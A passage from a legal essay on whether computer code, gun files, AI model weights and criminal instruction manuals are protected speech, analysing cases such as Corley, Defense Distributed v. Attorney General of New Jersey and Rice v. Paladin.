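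The ruling barely tests how demanding that scrutiny is, because Huang spent most of his brief arguing for strict scrutiny and said little about the alternative. An earlier stage of the case suggests that the government can fail to satisfy it. *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (Pillard, 2024) recounts that the trial judge refused in 2019 to dismiss the two men's claims about their own projects. At that point the government had not shown that the law burdened no more of their speech than necessary.

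Green lost because publishing his book posed no legal risk to him. The government's lawyer told the court that he could legally publish it even if it contained enough code for a reader to assemble a circumvention tool. Officials had made a similar distinction in the 1990s between Schneier's book and Karn's disk. In Green's case the distinction comes from the statute, which applies only to things designed or marketed for circumvention, or with little other commercial use. An academic book meets none of these conditions.

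Green and Huang then dropped the claims about their own projects and argued that the DMCA was unconstitutional as a whole. Pillard rejected this argument in August 2024, writing that trafficking in circumvention tools is no more expressive than selling lock picks to people who want to break into bookshops. Much of what the law forbids, such as bypassing the locks on a car's software, has no connection with speech, so a few troubling applications could not invalidate the whole statute.

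Pillard also rejected the argument that the DMCA sets up a licensing system for speech. Every three years the Librarian of Congress exempts certain users, such as documentary filmmakers who need short clips, from the ban on defeating locks. Pillard distinguished this from the newspaper-rack permits in *Lakewood*, the case Fletcher had relied on in *Bernstein*, because every newspaper rack distributes speech, while the people who defeat digital locks include repair technicians and music pirates. She left open a challenge by someone whose own speech the law burdens too heavily or who can show that an exemption favours a viewpoint.

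Pillard went further than Newman, who had treated the posting of DeCSS as partly speech. She described trafficking as conduct that is not inherently expressive, but she was judging a statute that covers many activities. Tatel's opinion is the closer precedent for a publisher who wants to post particular code, and he assumed that such code is speech.

### Corley after Reed

The Supreme Court changed the test for content neutrality between *Corley* and *Green*. In *Corley*, Newman had quoted the Court's earlier statement that the government's purpose is "the controlling consideration". In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Court struck down a town's rules that set different limits for political, ideological and directional signs, and held that judges must look at a law's wording before its purpose. Armijo's *The Content-Discrimination Two-Step Post-Reed and Austin* explains that a law is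 content-based and presumptively unconstitutional if its text draws distinctions based on a speaker's message, even if the government's motive is harmless. In *Reed*, the Court also said that some laws draw such distinctions subtly, by defining speech in terms of its "function or purpose". Someone challenging a rule on what code does would quote that phrase.

The Court narrowed *Reed* in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022). According to a summary by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), Austin allowed digital displays on signs that advertised something at the same location, but not on signs advertising something elsewhere. An inspector had to read a sign to know which rule applied. The Court nevertheless held, six to three, that the distinction was content-neutral, because the message mattered only for working out where the advertised thing was. It added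 that a rule based on function is content-based when function stands in for subject matter.

Tatel called this decision "virtually dispositive". Officials may have to read a program to find out what it does, but nothing else in the program matters under the DMCA. The comparison slightly overstates the similarity, because a business's location doesn't depend on what its sign says, while a program's function depends on the program's own text. *City of Austin* establishes that a law can be content-neutral even if someone has to read the speech to apply it, but not that a program's function is separate from its content.

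Two Supreme Court decisions from 2025 also help governments. In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Court upheld a law that banned the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny because Congress wanted to keep China from collecting data on about 170 million American users. Officials had also worried that China might manipulate which videos people saw, a reason the challengers called content-based, but the Court found that Congress would have passed the law because of the data concern alone. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Court applied intermediate scrutiny to the Texas age-check law even though the law applied to websites because of their sexual content. Minors have no right to see such material, so the Court treated the burden on adults as incidental. Newman reasoned similarly in *Corley*,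 treating code's functional capability as unprotected and the burden on the programmer's communication as incidental. But *Paxton* grew out of a long line of cases about children and obscenity, and neither 2025 decision concerned code.

*Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) is a reason for caution about this view. Colorado had banned therapy intended to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who only talked with her clients, sued. Two lower courts upheld the ban, reasoning that it regulated professional conduct and affected speech only incidentally, as *The First Amendment in Therapy* recounts. The Supreme Court disagreed, eight to one. Gorsuch (2026) found that the ban as applied to her discriminated by viewpoint, and sent the case back for strict scrutiny. SCOTUSblog, a news site on the Court, reports that he strongly hinted the ban would fail.

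Colorado had nothing to regulate in Chiles's case except what she said to her clients, whereas DeCSS unlocks DVDs regardless of what it tells a reader. Newman's reasoning therefore probably survives these decisions, but in a narrower form than he gave it. The text of the law has to name a technical ability, and if it names a message instead, the government cannot save the law by citing a practical purpose.

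### Does a program's function follow from the information in it?

Corley's lawyers argued that the ban singled out a topic, techniques for getting around CSS, and there is a good reason to agree. DeCSS unlocks DVDs because it contains exact instructions for unlocking them, so a programmer who alters the steps changes both what a reader learns and what the computer does. Newman's comparison with the engraved key is misleading because the key still opens the cell after a locksmith files off the slogan, whereas DeCSS would stop working if someone removed the information from it. A law against every program that unlocks DVDs therefore also bans every complete statement of the method in a programming language.

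The Second Circuit could accept all of this, because its test depends on why the law applies. The ban would cover a version of DeCSS scrambled so thoroughly that no human could follow it, as long as the program still worked, but not an article describing the weaknesses of CSS. A law aimed at the information would have had the opposite results. Kaplan's order did not forbid Corley's account of how CSS was broken, and the government later accepted Green's book. Corley did lose something, since an article is less exact than code, and Newman weighed that loss when he asked whether the ban burdened too much speech.

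This answer works well for a finished tool such as DeCSS, but less well when computers can also act on ordinary language. Newman noted in 2001 that rudimentary programs could already turn English descriptions into source code, and predicted that computers would increasingly be able to carry out instructions written for people. He used this to argue that programs are speech, but it also supports the opposite side. If a computer can act on a precise English description, the description has a functional capability too, and a government could claim the power to restrict it under intermediate scrutiny. The problem is no longer hypothetical, because AI systems now write programs from English descriptions every day.

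Function alone therefore cannot set the limit of the government's power. Kaplan's reasoning about causation adds one limit, because it requires evidence that publishing a particular thing will predictably lead to harm that nobody can contain. The wording of the DMCA adds a second, because it covers only things that people design, market or mainly use for circumvention. With both limits, Newman's rule still covers DeCSS but not a textbook or a research paper, even if an AI system could turn the paper into a working tool.

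### A ban on weights that enable cyberattacks

Suppose Congress banned the release of weights for any model that can break into well-defended computer networks with little human help, and suppose the First Amendment covers weights, which is disputed. Newman's reasoning fits this law quite well. The law would apply because of what the model can make computers do, regardless of what opinions the model expresses or whether anyone can learn anything from the weights. The interest in protecting hospitals, banks and power grids from intrusion is at least as important as the interest in protecting films.

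Kaplan's points about causation also apply to model weights. Running a large model takes more equipment than running DeCSS, and the user has to choose a target. But when a model plans and carries out an attack, the user doesn't need the understanding that a person needs to follow a blueprint. People who download the weights can pass on perfect copies, and the developer cannot recall them.

The ban could still fail intermediate scrutiny. DeCSS had one main use, while a general-purpose model that can attack networks can also translate, teach and write software. A ban on its weights would therefore prevent far more lawful activity. The government could reply that people may still use the model through the developer's servers, much as Newman told film students to use a camcorder. Access through servers would satisfy many users, but not researchers who need to examine or alter the weights.

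A developer could also offer the kind of evidence that Corley lacked, for instance that it can remove the model's attack skills before release, or that a delay of some months would give defenders time to fix the weaknesses the model can find. The government would then have to explain why these measures are inadequate, perhaps by showing that downloaders can restore the removed skills with a little further training. The outcome would depend heavily on this technical evidence.

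Congress would also have to draft the ban to respect Newman's distinction between code and recipes. A model that carries out attacks may also generate explanations of them for people. If the law applied because of the explanations, the harm would depend on a reader understanding and acting on them, as with a recipe. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court reviewed a ban on supporting terrorist groups as it applied to people who wanted to give such groups training and advice. The government argued that the ban regulated conduct. The Court upheld the ban, but under a more demanding test than *O'Brien*, because the ban applied to these people on account of what they said.

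### A ban on models that express disfavoured opinions

Suppose Congress banned the release of models that argue for open borders, or for closed ones. The ban would be content-based under *Reed*, because an official would have to read a model's answers and decide what opinion they express. A government lawyer might describe it as another rule on functional capability, since producing text is something a model makes a computer do. That argument would fail at the first step of Newman's test, because the government could not justify the ban without referring to what the text says. In *City of Austin*, a sign's message mattered only as a clue to its location, whereas here the message is the entire reason for the ban. Because the ban would also disfavor one side of a debate, it would face the objection that Gorsuch raised against Colorado's law.

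The government could not easily avoid First Amendment scrutiny by arguing that weights are mere data. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court reviewed a law that kept pharmacies from selling information about doctors' prescriptions to certain buyers. As Krause reads the decision, the Court assumed that the information was a mere commodity and still struck the law down, because the state wanted to suppress marketing messages that conflicted with its goals.

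A ban on models that discuss immigration, whatever view they express, would be a closer case. According to the legal news site CAFE, Justice Kagan suggested in *Chiles* that strict scrutiny might not apply to a content-based law that favours no side. But Newman's reasoning would not help the government defend the ban, because it covers only laws that apply regardless of content.

A legislature might still try to describe persuasion as a technical ability, for example by banning models "capable of mass manipulation". A court could test that label by asking whether the harm would still occur if nobody read the model's output. A network that a model has broken into would still be compromised, but text can persuade only people who read it, so the government could justify such a ban only by what the text might lead readers to believe.

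## The 2026 gun-file decision and the view that purely functional code is not covered

In *Corley*, Judge Newman first found that DeCSS was speech and only then considered what it could make a computer do. The Third Circuit considered function earlier in its analysis in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, decided on 12 February 2026. Writing for a unanimous panel, Judge Krause held that the First Amendment does not apply to code unless the person claiming its protection shows that the use at issue expresses something. This order benefits governments because, if the challenger fails at the first step, the state never has to produce the evidence that intermediate scrutiny requires.

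### The letter, the crime and the files

Defense Distributed is a Texas company that publishes what it calls "digital firearms information", including files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that people can make on a 3D printer. The gun has no serial number, so the police cannot trace it. The company posted files in 2012 and 2013 and again briefly in 2018. Its lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), report millions of downloads in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*.

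In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general sent the company a cease-and-desist letter. The company had until 1 August to stop publishing printable-gun files for use by New Jersey residents, or the state would take legal action under its general law of public nuisance and negligence. The company took the files off its website by the end of July. Until November it sold them by mail on USB drives and memory cards.

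The state legislature then made it a crime to print a gun without being a registered or licensed manufacturer, and a separate crime to distribute certain files to anyone in New Jersey who is not such a manufacturer. The second crime covers computer-aided design files, and other code or instructions stored and displayed as a digital model, if they "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun, a magazine or a gun part. "Distribute" includes displaying, sharing and advertising. According to Blackman and Flores, the attorney general singled out the company's founder, Cody Wilson, at the signing ceremony and warned, "we will come after you". The company has published online again since 2020, but it screens visitors and refuses people in New Jersey who have no federal firearms licence.

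How much such a file communicates depends partly on its format. A designer usually draws the object first in computer-aided design (CAD) software and can then export it in a simpler format such as .stl, which describes the surface as a mesh of triangles. A program called a slicer then divides the shape into thin layers and lists the movements the printer must make. An engineer can open the CAD file, study how the parts fit together and change their dimensions, but few people would learn much from the list of printer movements.

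Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose members want the files, explained little of this in their complaint. They distinguished CAD files, which are not ready to print, from computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) files, which are. They listed formats ranging from plain text to .stl and several types of engineering file, but did not say which technical formats were CAD and which were CAM.

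### A complaint the plaintiffs chose not to amend

The plaintiffs sued in Texas in July 2018, but after a long dispute between federal courts over where the case belonged, it ended up in New Jersey. The state asked the trial court to dismiss it. At that stage, before seeing any evidence, the judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, ignores bare legal conclusions, and asks whether the facts would plausibly entitle the plaintiffs to win.

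The plaintiffs argued that all computer code is protected expression. Judge Michael Shipp disagreed in September 2023, and found too little detail in the complaint to tell whether their own code was expressive. He dismissed the complaint but allowed them to amend it and told them what to add. They appealed instead. Their choice makes sense if they wanted a ruling that all code is speech, because such a rule would have made the missing details irrelevant. It also left the appeals court with only the complaint that Shipp had found inadequate.

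Krause found two defects in the complaint. First, the plaintiffs had not identified which files the New Jersey law restricted. One of their examples was a text file about federal gun legislation, which the law plainly does not restrict. Another was "files concerning" the Liberator, a description that could include a history of the pistol. Second, even if the law did restrict some of the files, the plaintiffs had not shown that those files were expressive. They had said only that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract".

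The law does not restrict the files that are most obviously expressive, such as the text on gun legislation. The plaintiffs therefore needed to explain what the printable models express, and they had said very little about that.

The first defect is less convincing than the second. Krause herself describes Defense Distributed as publishing files that let anyone with a 3D printer produce a working pistol. The state had written to the company about such files, and the plaintiffs had conceded elsewhere in their argument that the law clearly covered some of what they published. The complaint was badly organised, but it was not hard to guess which files were in dispute. The second defect is more serious because even a correct guess about what the files do would not show what they express.

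### Coverage depends on how people use the code

Krause agreed with the Second, Sixth and Ninth Circuits that the First Amendment can cover computer code. But because code is "inherently functional", she held, a court cannot assume that it does. The challenger must show that the particular use of the code that the law burdens involves expressing or communicating ideas. Purely functional code, with no expressive purpose, use or intent, falls outside the First Amendment. To decide whether code is covered, a court considers five factors:

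- the technical nature of the code, for example whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it in context, including precisely how its writer or user interacts with it;
- who is communicating through the code and who is meant to receive the communication, which may be a person or only a machine;
- the purpose for which the code operates, which may be to perform a function, to express an idea, or both;
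- what the code communicates, if anything.

Bernstein's Snuffle and Junger's teaching programs would do well on this test. Bernstein wrote Snuffle in source code that other cryptographers could study, and he used it both to explain a method and to criticise the export rules. A list of printer movements that a company sends to a customer, who loads it into a printer without reading it, is at the other extreme. A CAD file for a pistol is somewhere in between, because one person may download it to study the trigger and publish an improved design, while another only wants a gun. Krause acknowledged that CAD and CAM files do not fit neatly into the distinction between source and object code, and she did not decide how to classify them.

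She also did not say how much expression is enough. She excludes only "purely functional" code, which seems to suggest that any genuine expressive use would bring a file within the First Amendment. Since most code has some readers, little code would be excluded. But she also requires the challenger to show that the particular use burdened by the law is expressive. On that stricter reading, a company that supplies files to people who print them could not rely on the fact that engineers study them. Later courts will have to choose between these readings, and the choice could decide a case about a file that some people print and others study.

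### Commands to a machine

Some of Krause's support comes from the Second Circuit, which decided *Corley*. In that case, Newman had relied on *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), which concerned software that generated buy and sell signals for currency futures. The seller meant customers to follow the signals mechanically. The Second Circuit held that the First Amendment did not cover software sold for use in this way, because it was designed to produce action "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient".

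Krause read the two decisions as drawing a distinction based on whom the programmer is addressing. Commands to a computer are never speech in the constitutional sense, even though engineers may call them communication. What a program communicates to an ordinary user is sometimes speech, depending on whether it engages the user's mind. Code that one programmer writes for another to understand is speech, and *Corley* applied this to both source code and object code.

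Blackman and Flores read *Vartuli* differently. They point out that the Second Circuit distinguished the trading software from software that people distribute to convey information or opinions. In their view, First Amendment coverage depends on whether code communicates with human beings, regardless of what else it can do.

Under both readings, the First Amendment does not cover code that only a machine receives. They differ on files that go both to people who read them and to people who only run them. DeCSS was such a file, since programmers and film pirates could download it from the same page. Newman treated posting it as speech without first asking how many of the people who downloaded it were programmers. *Corley* therefore supports the distinction Krause drew from it, but gives weaker support for using that distinction to deny First Amendment coverage to a publicly posted file. However,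 Newman had undisputed evidence that programmers read both source and object code, while the New Jersey plaintiffs offered no comparable evidence about gun files.

### Musical scores and viruses

In *Junger*, Judge Martin had compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Krause rejected the comparison. She reasoned that writing and playing music are always expressive, so a score has no purely functional use, while code often has one. Code runs cars and home appliances, and programmers may tinker with it, as a mechanic does with an engine, until it performs the task they want.

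This argument holds even for a player piano, which plays from a paper roll with no musician present, because its output is still music, whereas a 3D printer that follows a gun file produces an object that need not express anything. Krause's argument is weaker when she adds that a score, unlike code, cannot make an inexpressive act occur "by the very fact of its having been written". Code cannot do that either, because somebody has to run it.

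She also adopted Kerr's objection to *Junger*, that an act does not become speech just because it could teach somebody something, and applied it to harmful software. Laws against distributing viruses or ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional, and the First Amendment does not give manufacturers complete immunity when defective code in their products hurts someone. She concluded that blanket protection for code is unworkable.

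This argument does not establish Krause's conclusion that purely functional code is not covered. A court can hold that the First Amendment covers code and still uphold a law against viruses, just as the Second Circuit held that it covered DeCSS and upheld the ban on it. Neither *Junger* nor *Corley* gave code complete protection. Krause carefully distinguishes coverage from protection early in her opinion, but here she treats an argument against unlimited protection as if it settled the question of coverage.

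A better argument for her threshold is that many laws affect software. If the First Amendment covers all code that anyone could read, a manufacturer could demand intermediate scrutiny of a safety rule for the software in a car's brakes. The government would probably win, but it would first have to defend the rule with evidence, and it would face the same demand over medical devices, banking systems and lifts. A threshold test would avoid those cases. But under that test, courts also wouldn't scrutinize a bad law if a publisher failed to show that the restricted code expresses anything.

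### Aeronautical charts

Krause considered navigational charts a closer comparison than musical scores. Her main authority was *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a Ninth Circuit case. Two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms had picked and eaten wild mushrooms, fallen severely ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher, partly under product liability law, which can make the seller of a defective product pay even if the seller was not careless.

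The plaintiffs in *Winter* pointed out that other courts had applied product liability to inaccurate charts for pilots. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher, answering that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, whereas a book about mushrooms is "pure thought and expression". Krause placed code for machines closer to the chart. To explain the difference, she also quoted Robert Post, whose work on encryption code came later. Post's explanation was that a chart's readers depend on it and do not enter into a discussion with its author.

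The chart comparison is useful because it goes beyond *Vartuli*, which concerned customers who were meant to follow signals without thinking. A chart is full of information that a pilot has to read and think about, but the pilot still uses it as an instrument. Someone might likewise read a gun file closely while setting up a printer and still use it only as a tool.

The chart cases are weaker precedent than Krause suggests, however, because they decided who is liable when a faulty chart causes a plane crash, not whether a state may make it a crime to publish an accurate one. The Ninth Circuit's remarks about charts in *Winter* were also unnecessary to its decision, since the case was about a book. A court could reasonably let injured pilots sue a chart's publisher and still apply the First Amendment to a law that bans charts. The analogy also needs a limit, because people rely on medical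 dosage tables and cookery books in much the same way.

### Information as speech

The plaintiffs also argued that their files are covered because they are information, and that the Supreme Court has said creating and sharing information is speech. They relied on *Sorrell*, the case about prescription records, and *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001).

In *Bartnicki*, someone illegally recorded a mobile-phone call between two union leaders about a teachers' pay dispute, and the recording was passed on and broadcast, although wiretapping laws prohibited disclosing it. The Supreme Court treated that prohibition as a regulation of pure speech, because a person who hands over such a tape, like one who hands over a pamphlet, wants the recipient to learn what it says. Krause drew attention to that purpose and noted that the call was already the kind of speech the First Amendment most clearly protects,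 because it concerned a public issue. She concluded that *Bartnicki* does not establish a rule for information in general.

She read *Sorrell* just as narrowly, treating its sentence about information as dictum because the Court had assumed the records were a mere commodity and struck the law down anyway.

Krause is right about what these cases had to decide, but the Supreme Court used broader language. In *Bartnicki*, it endorsed a line from the Third Circuit's own earlier decision in the same case, which said that if disclosing and publishing information are not speech, it is hard to imagine what is. Applying that line to every digital file would still be risky. Any file contains information in the engineer's sense, including a virus and the software in a dishwasher. If containing such information were enough for coverage, the First Amendment would cover all code.

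Her reading of *Sorrell* also limits what a state can do with code that the First Amendment does not cover. If the Court could strike down a restriction on a commodity because the state wanted to silence a message, a ban on a purely functional file for the same reason should also fail. The New Jersey plaintiffs alleged that the legislature had acted specifically to stop Defense Distributed. That alone would not prove viewpoint discrimination, because the state could have been targeting the company's guns rather than its opinions. Krause did not discuss the point.

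### What the court did not decide

The Third Circuit found that it had too little information to tell whether the First Amendment covers the gun files. It therefore did not decide whether they are protected, applied no level of scrutiny to the New Jersey law, and did not consider whether the law is content-based, imposes a prior restraint or restricts too much speech. Several accounts overstate the ruling. The gun news site AmmoLand titled its article *Third Circuit Rules 3D-Printed Gun Files Are Not Protected Speech* (2026), and a headline on the gun-rights site Mr. Colion Noir said that the First Amendment does not protect the files.

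Bloomberg Law's *NJ Ghost Gun Design Ban Upheld in Coding-as-Speech Case* (2026) is partly right in its headline. Krause did reject one constitutional challenge on its merits. The plaintiffs argued that the phrase "may be used to program" was too vague, because one programmer can use a file that is useless to another. She answered that the law depends on what the file can do, not on an individual's skill, and that this is a question of fact a jury can decide. She dismissed the Second Amendment claim because no plaintiff had alleged that anyone tried to print a gun and was prevented. Neither ruling establishes that the ban is consistent with the First Amendment.

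Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* presents the outcome as confirmation that states may restrict the sharing of these files, which goes further than the holding. Everytown is a gun-control organisation that had filed a brief supporting New Jersey. The losing side was more accurate on this point. Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) attributed the dismissal largely to technicalities and "perceived factual deficiencies". In April, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case.

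The dismissal is final for these plaintiffs, but another publisher could bring a similar claim with a fuller complaint, which might describe each type of file, what a person sees on opening it, who downloads it and why, and what design ideas it conveys. Two weeks after the ruling, as Blackman and Flores recount, a federal trial court in Florida found Krause's approach persuasive in *CTRLPew v. Chiu*. It adopted the five factors and refused temporary relief because the challenger had not supplied the facts needed to apply them.

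### The case for considering function later

In August 2026 the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. Blackman and Flores argue that Krause considered function too early in the analysis. As they read *Junger*, the First Amendment covers code that communicates, and what the code can do matters only when a court considers whether the government has justified its law. They compare such code to threats and incitement to violence, which also have practical effects. The Supreme Court accepts that these are speech and asks when the government may punish them.

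The comparison is strong on the order of the questions, but threats and incitement work only through a listener who understands them. A printer doesn't understand a gun file, and its owner may not either. Krause could accept everything the Supreme Court has said about threats and still require evidence that a file communicates something to a person. Blackman and Flores have another answer in Justice Barrett's 2024 concurrence about social media companies, where she wrote that an algorithm may simply carry out people's expressive choice. On that view, a file can run on a machine and also express its author's ideas. But the author must still have made an expressive choice, and the New Jersey dispute was over whether the plaintiffs had described one.

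The lawyers' second argument is that gun files do not run themselves. The complaint called them "mere information stores". Making a gun also takes other software, equipment, materials and human judgement, so the lawyers compare the files to blueprints. The court had to accept those factual claims at the dismissal stage. The claims distinguish a gun file from DeCSS, which unlocked a film after little more than a click, and suggest that Newman's reasoning about instant effects applies less well to printing.

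They do not show that the files are expressive, though, because a purely functional object such as a key also needs a person to operate it. The important question is whether the user has to understand the design, as a builder has to understand a blueprint, or can print it without knowing how it works. The answer probably varies by format, and the complaint did not explain how. If a skilled person must interpret and adapt a CAD file before printing it, that would support coverage under Krause's own test.

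The most practical objection is about timing, because a plaintiff must now explain the code's technical nature, use, participants, purpose and message in its first filing. Blackman and Flores say that for an unfamiliar technology this can amount to demanding expert testimony before anyone has gathered evidence. The judges in *Bernstein* and *Corley* had far more evidence, since cryptographers had given statements in the first case and the second had gone to trial. Blackman and Flores also say that the Supreme Court has refused to place whole media outside the First Amendment, citing its decisions on films in 1952, the internet in 1997 and video games in 2011.

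The objection is strong for someone who shares code without knowing who will use it, or who cannot afford an expert. It is less persuasive for Defense Distributed, which makes and distributes gun files and could have described its own products without any documents from the state. Judge Shipp had also told the company what was missing and given it time to add it. A later court could address most of the objection by accepting a plain description of the files and their uses at the start, and leaving disputes between experts for trial.

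New Jersey initially waived its right to answer the petition, but the Court requested a response, and the state filed a brief opposing review on 25 November, according to the docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). Krause's opinion gives the state two strong arguments against review. The plaintiffs never identified which files the law restricts, a defect that would remain even if the justices adopted *Junger*. They also turned down the chance to provide facts that might have shown their code was expressive.

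Blackman and Flores reply that more technical detail would not remove the disagreement between *Junger* and the Third Circuit, and that the thin record lets the justices decide the legal rule without distraction from disputed facts. But they ask the Court whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code" without further signs of expressiveness. They assume an answer to Krause's fifth factor, what the code communicates, when they call the code "communicative." The justices might prefer a case in which the publisher has shown what its files communicate to the people who open them.

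## Mendelsohn, Rice v. Paladin, and the view that instructions for crime are unprotected

Under Krause's test, a publisher must show that its code expresses something. Under another group of cases, the government can punish people for supplying instructions even when those instructions clearly communicate, in code or in ordinary English. The defendants sold a betting program, drug recipes or a murder manual, or taught bomb-making. The judges considered how closely the instructions served a crime, whether they had any other use, and above all what the supplier knew or intended.

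The legal basis for this view is *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), in which unions had picketed an ice distributor to force it into an illegal agreement. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect speech that is "an integral part" of a crime. For example, a bank robber's note to the teller is unprotected, even though it is written speech.

### A program for bookmakers

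Martin Mendelsohn and Robert Bentsen sold SOAP, the Sports Office Accounting Program, which a bookmaker could use to record bets, track customers' balances, recalculate odds and add a fee. SOAP could also erase all the records quickly, and a second program could recover them. They mailed a disk from Las Vegas to an undercover policeman in California who was posing as a bookmaker. A jury convicted them of conspiring to send betting equipment across state lines and of aiding and abetting its transport.

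The defendants compared SOAP to an instruction manual. They asked the trial judge to tell the jury to acquit unless it found that they had intended to incite a crime that was likely to happen. The judge refused, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed the convictions. In *U.S. v. Mendelsohn* (1990), Judge Canby wrote that the question was whether SOAP was protected speech, not whether it was speech at all. He allowed that a program might deserve protection in other circumstances, but found this one "too instrumental in and intertwined with the performance of criminal activity".

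A spreadsheet can do much of the same arithmetic, so the result depended heavily on the sellers' dealings with their customers. The sellers knew that most of their customers were illegal bookmakers. Bentsen had demonstrated the program to the supposed bookmaker and offered him further help. They had also sold SOAP to bettors, but had tried and failed to sell it to legal bookmakers. The program contained no explanation of legal loopholes and no argument for changing the gambling laws.

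Canby did not require proof that the sellers wanted anyone to break the law. The statute applies to anyone who "knowingly" sends betting equipment across state lines, and the defendants argued that this made it too broad. He replied that the First Amendment protects almost none of the equipment the statute covers, and that the statute exempts newspapers.

### Drug recipes by post

Eight years earlier, the same court had considered printed instructions. Gary Barnett sold instructions for making PCP and other illegal drugs by mail from his Brooklyn apartment, and advertised in *High Times*, a drug magazine. In June 1980 federal agents found one of his customers, Donald Hensley, sitting beside a working PCP laboratory in California and reading the instructions he had bought for $10. Barnett had also given Hensley the name of a chemical supplier. A pamphlet that Barnett sent to an agent posing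 as a customer explained how to order chemicals without attracting attention.

In *United States v. Barnett* (1982), Barnett pointed out that the Patent Office publishes the formula for PCP. Judge Alarcon did not answer this directly, but his reasoning suggests how a patent differs from Barnett's package. He held that the First Amendment is no defence "as a matter of law" for someone who uses print to counsel a crime. On the facts in the warrant application, Barnett had supplied essential information for the specific purpose of helping Hensley make PCP, and it did not matter that the two had never met. A chemist who files a patent does not do so for that purpose.

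The decision has two limits. First, it concerned a search warrant, so the government needed only probable cause, and Alarcon left Barnett's defences for trial. Second, aiding and abetting requires someone else to commit a crime. Barnett could be guilty of aiding Hensley, who had pleaded guilty to trying to make PCP, but not of aiding the agent, who received the same instructions and made nothing.

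### Hit Man

Lawrence Horn stood to receive about $2 million if his disabled eight-year-old son, Trevor, and his former wife, Mildred, both died. He hired James Perry, who killed them and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, in Maryland in March 1993. Perry had ordered *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors* from Paladin Enterprises' catalogue the year before. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.*, Judge Luttig (1997) lists more than a dozen ways Perry followed the 130-page manual, from how he found his client to how he disposed of the gun.

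The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. Paladin asked the judge to rule before trial that the First Amendment was a complete defence. For that purpose only, it conceded that it had marketed the book to attract and assist criminals, that it had known and intended that criminals would use it "upon receipt" to carry out murders for hire, and that it had assisted Perry. The families conceded that Paladin had also meant to sell to crime writers, police officers, criminologists and people who read about crime for entertainment. Both sides agreed that Paladin had known nothing of Perry's plans. Like Defense Distributed later, Paladin based its case on a broad legal rule that would have made unfavourable facts irrelevant.

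The trial judge ruled for Paladin under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that the government may punish advocacy of crime only if it is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the judge noted that a year had passed between the book's purchase and the murders, and that nothing in the book was a command to kill immediately.

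The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states, unanimously reversed the ruling in November 1997. Judge Luttig read *Brandenburg* as protecting people who argue that breaking the law is justified, because citizens must be free to criticize the laws they live under. *Hit Man* instead taught readers how to commit murder. If the imminence rule covered such instruction, he reasoned, prosecutors would also have to prove imminence for other crimes committed through words, such as conspiracy and extortion. He admitted that *Brandenburg* is "elliptical" and that the Supreme Court may have meant to protect even preparing a group for violence unless it amounts to incitement. But he concluded that the Court was discussing only political advocacy.

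He found support in tax cases. In *United States v. Freeman* (1985), Anthony Kennedy, then an appeals court judge, held that a speaker could raise a First Amendment defence for attacking the tax laws in general, but not for helping people file false returns. The same distinction mattered in a more recent Fourth Circuit case. Days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Ali Al-Timimi urged a group of young men to train with a militant organisation in Pakistan, and several went. In January 2026 Judge Wynn, in *United States of America v. Ali Al-Timimi* (2026), threw out the remaining convictions because Al-Timimi had not urged a concrete criminal plan or given operational assistance with a particular crime.

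An essay excerpted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) argues that less should depend on the name of the offence. Even if prosecutors charge solicitation instead of incitement, it argues, courts should consider free speech and ask whether the speech caused or threatened serious harm. That is a good reason to examine prosecutions based on vague encouragement, but it would not have helped Paladin, because a murderer had followed the detailed instructions Paladin published.

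### How a jury could infer intent

Luttig did not rely only on Paladin's concessions. He identified four kinds of evidence that could together persuade a jury that Paladin intended to help murderers:

- The book described itself as "an instruction book on murder".
- It urged readers to kill and reassured them about doing so.
- Paladin advertised it as a way to learn how a professional avoids getting caught, adding "For academic study only!", which a jury could take as sarcasm.
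- A jury could find that the book's only genuine use was to help people commit murder.

The last point is the weakest. Paladin had sold about 13,000 copies, and few of the buyers could have been contract killers. The families also conceded, for the motion only, that Paladin expected other readers. But even if most people bought the book out of curiosity, its text and advertising would still be evidence of Paladin's intent.

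Luttig also limited the decision. He assumed that a publisher of instructions for activities that can be lawful would not be liable merely because it foresaw or knew that someone might misuse them. He called the case "unique in the law" and sent it back for trial. The Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal in April 1998, according to SPLC's *Murder By the Book*.

### The federal law on bomb-making instructions

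Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb online. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) describes how Congress responded. The Senate first approved a ban on distributing such information if the distributor intended or knew that it "will be used" for a crime. Critics questioned whether the ban was constitutional, and Congress asked for a study instead. The Department of Justice reported in 1997 that the First Amendment would substantially limit any indiscriminate ban, but that the government could punish instruction that amounts to aiding a crime.

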